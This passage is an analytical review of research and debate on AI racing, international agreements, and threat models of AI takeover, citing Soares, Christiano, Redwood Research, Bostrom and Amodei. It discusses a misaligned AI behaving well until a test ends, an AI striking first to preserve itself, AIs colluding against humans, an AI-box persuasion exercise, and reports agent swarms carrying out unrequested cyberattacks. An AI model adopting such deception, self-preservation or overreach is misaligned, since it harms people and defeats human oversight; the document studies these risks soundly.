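*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In its model, three companies compete during the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that made all three companies slow down equally would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If they kept racing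 but had to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, the chance would still be 54%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrative. The comparison between one company slowing down and all of them doing so is probably more informative than the percentages. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

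Racing does not always make AI less safe. In Gan's analysis, companies benefit from extra months because safety researchers learn something during that time. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only make people live with dangerous systems for longer. Competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that a company may delay releasing a risky system to learn from a rival's experience. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that if two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

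Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that with many firms in the race, each spends more of its resources on speed and less on safety. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since a rival's disaster would ruin them too. With only a few firms, giving each one more resources brings AGI sooner but may make it safer, because they can spend more on both speed and safety (UChicago Harris, 2026).

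*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simple racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

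The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. When they explored the data further, they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though the evidence for this was weaker. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people would behave if a disaster would hurt everyone.

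Much of this research is about companies, and governments may behave differently, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it may gain less of a lead than it hopes and still take on the extra danger. Defenders of a national lead reply that a rival might race anyway.

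### Harari's paradox of trust

In Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), the historian Yuval Noah Harari says he asks people at leading AI companies why they are in such a hurry. Some answer that they would like to slow down but can't trust their competitors to do the same. When he then asks whether they can trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, they say yes.

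Harari finds it strange that people who distrust other humans trust an AI. Humans have had thousands of years to learn to trust one another, and most people now depend on strangers abroad for food, clothes and medicine. Nobody has experience with a superintelligence, let alone with many of them interacting with one another and with millions of people. Harari thinks distrust between humans is what makes AI so dangerous, so he asks, "how do we restore trust among humans before we develop super-intelligent AI?"

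The developers' two answers are logically consistent. A driver can trust her own brakes, which engineers have tested, and still distrust an oncoming driver, who may be drunk. Developers could similarly argue that they can train their AI, run it thousands of times, study what happens inside it and change it if they dislike the results, but can't do any of that with a rival's intentions.

But AI, unlike brakes, may have goals. Harari calls it an agent rather than a tool, and a misaligned agent that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. MIRI's researchers think developers cannot check what goals an AI has. If the researchers are right, the developers' kind of trust is reasonable in principle but premature for superintelligence.

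The two answers also conflict in practice. Developers need time to test an AI well enough to trust it, but they say their rivals leave them no time. The more they hurry because of their rivals, the less reason they have to say their AI can be trusted.

Some developers may race without trusting their own AI very much. Suppose a company thinks its own superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's would have a 30% chance. If it is sure one of them will be built, it may prefer to build its own first. The heads of two leading companies sound closer to this position than to the one Harari describes. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if all their competitors paused too.

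Harari's claim that distrust drives the race is better supported. *Racing to Ruin* finds that firms with too little trust race to disaster. However, trust in that model is only a belief that the rival is rational and will stop when stopping is in its interest. Enemies can believe that about each other, and inspections may help them to. Restoring trust between societies, which is Harari's larger hope, might make an agreement easier to reach, but states may not need to do it first. Trust between humans would not by itself make a superintelligence trustworthy, but it would give developers more time to learn how to build a trustworthy one.

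### Who is asking for agreement first

Most of the public calls for restraint are about AI itself. Unlike Carayannis and Draper, their supporters don't ask for an end to war.

The strongest calls are for a ban, as in the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. *Towards China-initiated actions on AI safety and governance* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including many Chinese professionals. MIRI wants a worldwide ban and has drafted an international agreement to enforce it.

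Jerome Glenn heads the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers. He wants governments to agree on rules before AGI arrives because he thinks it could lead to superintelligence that humans can't control. A panel he chaired reported to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly in 2025 and asked the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider a UN convention and an international agency.

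In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at AI companies made a more modest request. They signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They want governments to have the option of slowing down, but do not say that governments should use it now. Their reason is the race argument that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

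The companies' leaders followed in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours on a single Saturday. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies that were already ahead. Bueno de Mesquita thinks companies may want common rules for another self-interested reason, to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

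Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but said the situation was urgent and needed practical solutions.

On 29 September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan therefore expects that it could make AI somewhat safer but would not slow the race, since each company would still gain just as much by speeding up.

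Zeng and colleagues, a group of Chinese scientists, do not want to wait for a global agreement. They expect AGI within five to ten years and think international talks have produced no substantial action, because the United States and China do not trust each other to follow rules and nobody could enforce the rules. They urge China to act first by developing safety technology, sharing it with the world and passing enforceable laws at home. They argue that this would show rivals that China's commitment is genuine, and compare it to China cutting carbon emissions without waiting for Western countries to do the same.

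The models give this strategy some support. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, but Gan's results suggest competitors might not slow down by much. Most of the measures Zeng and colleagues propose would make Chinese AI safer without limiting how fast China develops it, so they might build trust without giving the United States a direct reason to slow down.

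## The argument that human unity would not change what a superintelligence does

The threat argument works only if human wars affect how a superintelligence treats people. Some researchers who fear superintelligence, including those at MIRI, think these wars would make little or no difference.

### An AI too strong to be afraid

A superintelligence that could defeat every army on Earth at once would be no safer if humans made peace with each other, so human quarrels would give it no reason to attack. Similarly, a navy has little reason to care whether two fishing villages are feuding or at peace, because neither village could sink its ships.

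In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that an advanced civilisation would need less than a trillionth of its resources to protect itself from humans. He thought this would leave less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it. Another commenter said the AI could stop people from building a rival without killing them. It could assign several superintelligent police officers to each person, since running them would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

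Supporters of the threat argument can reply that no AI starts out this strong. According to a review in The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. Christiano himself thinks a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, likewise concludes that a less powerful AI would probably kill a larger share of humanity. Such an AI would find it harder to be confident of winning without killing, and might go on killing after a partial victory to keep its power.

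This dangerous period may begin before superintelligence arrives. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources. The period may also continue afterward. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) points out that a superintelligence might have to overcome billions of humans and perhaps billions of capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agents could work together and leave humans out, but Kraus thinks developers might be able to prevent widespread collusion even among imperfectly aligned agents.

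Nobody knows how long an AI would remain vulnerable. MIRI expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. One commenter on Soares's post guessed that this step would take less than six months, and that developing technologies such as nanotechnology would then take closer to one year than ten.

The threat argument depends heavily on how long the period lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vulnerable AI has a 2% chance each month of going to war with humans if humans are divided, and a 1% chance if humans are at peace with each other. Peace would then reduce the total risk from about 11% to 6% over six months, and from about 70% to 45% over five years.

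The objection from power therefore weakens the claim that cooperation is necessary but does not defeat it. It limits the fear of attack to a period that might be short, and a divided world might get through a short period without war.

### Harm without hostility

Soares's post is about an AI that is as indifferent to people as a farmer ploughing a field is to whether the mice in it are at peace. He argues that the AI would kill people because it could use what they depend on. It could burn plants and animals for energy, which would let it do whatever it wanted slightly sooner. He recalled, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.

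People often reply that the rest of the universe contains far more energy, so the AI could leave Earth alone. Soares answers that the AI could take Earth's energy and the sun's too, and that Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its power. MIRI adds that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but that this is no reason for optimism because most of the goals it might have would be very bad for people.

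A peace treaty would not change what the AI in Soares's argument does. It does not fear people or learn from their wars, and it would need the same energy if people had lived in peace for centuries.

An aligned AI would not need the treaty either. If it reliably wanted people to live and flourish, it would not attack them for fighting each other. It might try to stop the fighting, but it could do that without a treaty.

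Supporters of the threat argument can reply that an AI might be aligned with one government rather than with humanity, and fight a war on that government's orders. Peace between states would therefore matter even if developers had solved alignment. Supporters can also argue that rivalry makes alignment less likely, but that point belongs to the race argument.

If someone in a divided world could align a superintelligence, the objection from motive defeats the claim that peace is necessary to prevent a war between AI and humanity. MIRI's researchers think nobody could align one with anything like current methods, but they think the obstacle is a lack of technical knowledge, which a peace treaty would not supply. Peace is not sufficient either, because a peaceful world that built an indifferent superintelligence could still lose everything.

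### How much an AI would gain by killing people

Christiano agrees that an AI takeover would be very dangerous, but thinks Soares is too confident that an AI's indifference would lead to everyone's death. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. The AI would give up more by keeping Earth liveable, because it would have to build its industry more slowly. Christiano thinks this delay would be closer to a month than a year, and would reduce the AI's eventual resources by only a minuscule amount.

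With so little at stake, even a very weak preference about humans could decide what the AI does. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thinks an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it, though it might also dislike people.

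Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was a war between powerful AIs. An AI that saved a few days by ignoring human needs would gain almost nothing in peacetime, but in a war it might gain a much larger share of everything. The other main causes he gave were a weak AI's struggle to take over and an AI whose goal conflicted with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He considered deaths from pure indifference possible but less likely than any of these.

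Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that did not care about humans at all. He accepted that the full case also requires showing that an AI is unlikely to care, and he thought making one care even a tiny amount was almost as hard as aligning it completely. He did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to replace people with an improved imitation, which he counted as killing them.

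Yudkowsky and Soares develop this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many people who want to preserve nature would still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly change people. Or it might grant every human wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wished for that.

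People also dispute whether an AI that cared only slightly about humans would give up anything for them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper cares slightly about apples but buys only peaches, and an AI might similarly prefer an extra galaxy to a living Earth every time. The author replied that he meant an AI that cared enough to make a small sacrifice. He thought such caring was fairly natural, since even people who mostly judge actions by their total benefits would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

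Redwood Research estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. The table breaks down the extinction risk by cause. The estimates do not cover the effect of peace between states, so the last column is based on the arguments above.

| Cause of extinction | Estimated chance | Could peace between states reduce it? |
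|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry destroys what people need to live | 15% | Probably not |
| The takeover itself, or the AI's efforts to keep power | About 5% | Yes, if fear of attack or access to weapons contributes |
| The AI wants to kill people | 4% | Perhaps, if military training produced the wish |

These are one researcher's rough guesses, and Soares would put the chance of extinction much higher. But most of the risk in the table comes from the cause that peace would affect least.

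Peace might do more to prevent the war between AIs that worries Christiano. Two hostile states could each build a superintelligence to fight the other, and the AIs might continue the conflict after their owners had lost control. Ending the hostility beforehand would remove one reason for the AIs to fight. But they could still fight over their own goals, and they would have no obvious reason to obey a treaty between governments they had overthrown.

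### Whether a united humanity would be more frightening

Peace might make people less likely to attack an AI but better able to do so. Governments that trusted one another could agree to switch off every copy of a dangerous system on the same day, while governments at war might refuse, especially if the system was helping them win.

Human unity could make a frightened AI more or less likely to strike first. Consider again the AI that has an 80% chance of surviving if it strikes first and a 40% chance if it waits and humans attack. It does better by waiting if the chance of an attack is below one third. If united humans could cut its chance of surviving an attack to 10%, it would wait only if it put the chance of an attack below about 22%, so in this case unity makes a first strike more tempting.

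But a united humanity might also be harder to defeat. If unity reduced the AI's chance of surviving its own first strike from 80% to 60%, the AI would wait as long as it thought the chance of a human attack was below about 44%. Unity could therefore make the AI less or more likely to strike first, depending on whether it strengthened human defence or human attack more.

Division gives an AI possible allies. Redwood Research suggests that an AI taking over might kill fewer people to keep human allies while it still needed them. In 2002, Yudkowsky ran an exercise in which someone played an AI trapped in a box and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. The Spectator recounts that at least two gatekeepers agreed, although the "AI" had nothing of value to offer. An AI in a world at war, however, could promise one side victory.

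Some people hope that divisions among AIs would protect humans. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that rival AIs would probably still work together to take power from people. He compared them to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another while conquering everyone else. Others replied that cooperation is difficult for AIs too, and that some AIs might prefer to make deals with humans.

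These points count against the threat argument, which expects unity to reassure an AI, but they also give states a different reason to cooperate. If an AI is misaligned, people should want to be able to stop it, even if that ability alarms it. Carayannis and Draper want their treaty to show an AI that humanity is peaceful and also to let humans retaliate together if the AI breaks it. For that to work, the AI would have to believe that humans would not attack unless it broke the treaty.

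The objection therefore weakens the claim that unity is necessary to keep an AI peaceful, but it does not show that a divided world would be safer. An AI with human allies might be less likely to start a war against all of humanity but more likely to gain control without one.

### Reputation and other human motives

Carayannis and Draper hope that an AI might respect a peace treaty partly to avoid disgrace among nations. People care about disgrace because their ancestors lived in groups and needed one another's help, but an AI has no such ancestors. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) similarly gives lust for power as an example of a human motive that nobody should assume an AI will have, and the same reasoning applies to shame.

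An AI might instead learn to value peace from the society around it, as in the example of an AI that takes on Iceland's outlook. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this too. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suggest that picking up values from one's surroundings is peculiar to humans, perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal life.

The best reply is that developers train today's models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models do have a kind of human inheritance. One commenter on Soares's post expected AIs trained on human culture to learn to respect other beings' boundaries. An AI with this value would leave humans alone because they were already there, even if it wasn't especially fond of them, and it would do the same for a species of intelligent octopus.

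However, human writing describes broken treaties as well as kept ones, and contains plenty of admiration for conquerors. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that if an AI came to care about whatever people wrote about, it would care about Hell as much as Heaven. Soares accepts that language models understand something of human values, but he does not think that being able to predict what a caring person would say means a model cares. Experiments can test how current models behave, but a superintelligence might behave differently once it had more options.

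The charge of anthropomorphism, or wrongly attributing human qualities to something, is weaker against the fear of attack. In Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, Karnofsky compares an AI's aims to those of a chess program, which plans its moves to reach checkmate without any human-like feelings. An AI could likewise protect itself without such feelings, because surviving would help it achieve its other goals. Even an AI that had only copied self-preservation from human stories could be dangerous if it acted on it.

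This objection therefore casts doubt on only one of the threat argument's mechanisms. An AI without any sense of honour might still strike first to survive.

### Bees, wolves and horses

A more hopeful view is that a powerful AI might stay at peace with people because both sides benefited, however people treated one another. Many species that could hurt each other live in peace. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among them even though the wolves could easily eat their young. Zoologists think the wolves find more rodents near the monkeys and may keep other predators away. Humans could probably wipe out honeybees but protect them because they pollinate crops. People keep bees even though colonies sometimes rob one another's hives.

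Species also coexist without helping each other. Swimmers avoid jellyfish because moving away is easier than exterminating them, and most people never think about plankton. On this view, extra intelligence would give an AI new ways to avoid people or cooperate with them as well as new ways to kill them, so there is no reason to assume it would choose violence.

But human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species, whose habitats people cleared for other purposes. Jellyfish are fortunate that people have little use for the places where they live. A superintelligence that wanted Earth's energy and materials would be harder to avoid than people are.

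Mutual benefit can also end. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. He expects the number of cows to fall too if laboratories learn to grow meat. An AI might trade with people only until it could turn the atoms in their bodies into something more useful.

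Some people think a superintelligence would trade with humans because the two could communicate. Ants could clean pipes and other places that are hard for humans to reach, but people can't explain the job to them or agree on a payment. An AI could easily negotiate with humans. One argument in the LessWrong discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* is that trade usually fails because the two sides cannot coordinate, rather than because one is much stronger. The opposing argument there is that people might exterminate mosquitoes even if they could trade with them, and that killing people might take a superintelligence less time and fewer resources than making a deal.

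Institutions might make a deal more attractive. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training superintelligent systems to avoid risks, paying them for their work and enabling people to make credible contracts with them. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article, argues that gradually transferring decisions to AI could lead to a close partnership, though it does not rule out a takeover. A separate problem is whether an AI would keep its side of a bargain once it no longer needed people.

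If mutual benefit kept a superintelligence peaceful in a divided world, human unity would not be necessary. The examples from nature show that such a peace is possible, but not that it would last between humans and an AI, so for now they only weaken the claim that unity is necessary. The peace would probably be strongest early on, while the AI still needed human workers, factories and power stations. The AI would also be most vulnerable to attack then, and a war between humans could destroy the things it was trading for.

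## The argument for going ahead without a global agreement

Many people who accept that a race to superintelligence is dangerous would still not wait for every major power to agree. Some fear that waiting would let a dictatorship take the lead. Others expect threats to restrain states better than treaties would, or think too many people would die because of the delay.

### A lead held by democracies

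Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to stay ahead of China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on. He saw no way to persuade those governments to stop.

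He fears that China's government could use AI to repress its people completely and perhaps to dominate other countries. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect those countries, because a powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. It might also help a government gain control of another country through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that no single moment would justify a nuclear response. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, a lead might keep growing until nobody could catch up.

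Amodei's remedy is to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thinks this would slow China down for a few years and give democracies a "buffer" they could use to build AI more carefully. For example, a country 18 months ahead could devote a year to extra safety work and still finish first, but a country three months ahead could not. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were about even, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology.

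Anthropic made a more detailed case in *2028* (2026). It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argued that tighter controls could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. It cited a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026. It also pointed to weaker safety practices in China, where only three of 13 leading AI laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best while the United States has a large lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it would gain commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

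The racing models partly support this view, since a developer with a bigger lead can take more precautions without losing it. But the lead makes AI safer only if the developer uses it for safety and the country behind does not respond by taking greater risks.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. National power also depends on factories, energy, alliances and much else, so it is unclear how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else. He asks, too, how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

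The security dilemma applies here too, because the more convincing the argument that a lead would let one country dominate the rest, the more reason China has to race, steal or attack. Anthropic itself reports that Chinese laboratories have smuggled chips and trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which suggests that they have responded to pressure partly by evading it. The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks in September 2026, when the United States was ahead. This fits Anthropic's prediction but does not show that the American lead is why China agreed.

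By then Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

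1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

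Critics attacked the plan from opposite directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that it would help China, the rival Amodei wants to stay ahead of. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, governance must extend beyond one coalition. It calls for a process at the UN General Assembly and an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

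Amodei also thinks governments can do a great deal at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares powerful AI to aircraft and proposes that independent evaluators test the most capable models and that governments be able to block any that pose unacceptable risks. He adds that stronger measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble material for nuclear weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. But careful developers cannot make the world safe by themselves if careless ones elsewhere can also build superintelligence.

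### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrent based on the hostile reaction that worries Amodei's critics. They expect states to prevent a rival from dominating them through AI, and want that expectation to deter states from trying. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other first because they fear retaliation.

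AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds a superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project either way, for instance with a cyberattack. If the state expects this, the threat alone may deter it.

Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to wreck any attempt to get ahead, so the states would not need to trust each other's restraint as hunters in a stag hunt must. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect states to threaten sabotage in any case, so they want measures to make the resulting standoff more stable.

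One reason to doubt its stability is that sabotage is a weaker threat than nuclear retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 10 from a successful bid for dominance and lose 2 if its rivals wrecked the project. If the chance of sabotage is *s*, the bid is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 2*s*, or 10 − 12*s*. The state will go ahead unless *s* is above about 83%. If success were worth 100, *s* would have to be above about 98% to deter it. The threat is therefore least reliable when a superintelligence would give its owner the most power. Rivals could make up for this by threatening more than the project, but that would bring them closer to war.

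Rivals also have to recognise a bid for dominance in time. A data centre that trains a superintelligence may look much like one that serves ordinary customers. Amodei's worry that there might be no clear moment for a nuclear response to an AI takeover also applies here. If rivals wait too long, the AI may be able to defend itself, but if they act too early, they may attack a harmless project.

False alarms could be common. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that a country's spies raise the alarm about 90% of the real bids and 5% of the other projects. Slightly more than half of the alarms would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would often hit a country that was not seeking dominance, and that country might retaliate.

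Fear of sabotage could also drive projects underground or into better-defended buildings, where rivals would find it harder to tell what the projects were for. Preparing for sabotage would strengthen the threat argument by giving a superintelligence more reason to expect an attack.

### A world authority that could become a tyranny

A treaty could replace threats of sabotage with inspections, but somebody would have to enforce it everywhere. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that the system for enforcing a worldwide ban might eventually lead to a kind of global totalitarianism. If enforcement were loose, AI development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

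How oppressive the authority would have to be depends on what it must watch. If dangerous AI can be built only with huge numbers of advanced chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and leave most people alone. But better methods reduce the number of chips required. If developers needed 100,000 chips today and that number halved each year, they would need about 100 after ten years, and inspectors would have to search many more buildings. Bostrom notes that, in an extreme case, people might be able to run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, which would make it ungovernable.

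Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better AI algorithms. This could keep the number of chips high, but the authority would have to police what researchers study as well as what companies build.

A worldwide ban might also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to getting into cold water, which a swimmer may keep putting off. People in power are usually neither very old nor very sick, so each new group of leaders might prefer to leave the risk to its successors. Competition would normally prevent endless delay, but a single international body would have no competitors.

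Supporters of a ban reply that a race also creates a risk of tyranny, and they think this risk is greater. Amodei's fears about surveillance and automated armies give them some support, because the first government to control a superintelligence might become a world dictatorship without any treaty.

The objection is much weaker against temporary agreements. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. He also finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on extra precautions, which would require no enforcement. However, such a pause would end when a competitor caught up, and he thinks current leads are only a few months.

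### The cost of delay

Bostrom's main argument is that people will keep dying while superintelligence is delayed. About 170,000 die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

His basic model makes four assumptions:

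- Only the interests of people who are alive now count.
- Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left to live.
- A successful superintelligence would reduce death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
- A failed one would kill everyone immediately.

Suppose the only choice is between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one, and people can expect to live another 1,400 years if the launch succeeds or 40 years without it. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that everyone dies. This is true as long as *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33%.

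People could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Let *p*₀ be the chance of catastrophe today and *g* the fraction by which it falls each year. Bostrom converts *g* into a continuous rate, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. If the launch happens after *t* years, average remaining life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

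The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second part multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance of success and the 1,400 years that success would bring. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number.

If the chance of catastrophe is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the chance of catastrophe would be about 19%, but about 21% of the people alive at the start would have died of other causes. Beyond that point, the additional ordinary deaths would outweigh the gain in safety. Average remaining life is about 910 years with a 9.4-year wait, 700 with an immediate launch, and only about 430 with a 50-year wait, even though a launch that late would be almost safe.

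*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

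The best wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is very high, and if it is fast, the work is soon done. The best wait also depends on how much people value the distant future. With a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, it rises from zero to 29 years if they value each year of life 3% less than the year before.

Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the actual system. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire. For example, it might exempt the armed forces and so push AI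 research towards weapons.

The same arithmetic gives a limit on how long to wait for cooperation. Suppose only a global agreement would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and it would cut that chance from 50% to 10%. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today should accept a delay of up to about 25 years to get the agreement. If it would cut the risk only from 20% to 10%, they should accept up to about five years. Someone who thinks catastrophe is about as likely as MIRI does could therefore accept Bostrom's method and still want cooperation first.

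His first assumption strongly affects the result, because human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. If all that mattered were whether humanity survives, and other dangers had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the best wait in the case with a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress would be about 38 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work. Concern for humanity's survival does not always rule out taking a risk, however. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concluded that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept an even higher risk.

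In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that counting life-years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. The reply was that people also want happy lives for their parents, who have less time to wait, and that concern for existing people could still be one part of a broader ethical view. Häggström was much harsher in *Full speed ahead*, where he read both Bostrom's paper and one of Amodei's essays as arguments for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. His description seems to fit the rush to AGI that Bostrom often recommends better than the pause that follows it.

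### Whether capability sets the pace

Amodei, Hendrycks and Bostrom all expect a superintelligence to change the world soon after it arrives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that capability alone determines how soon AI changes the world. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

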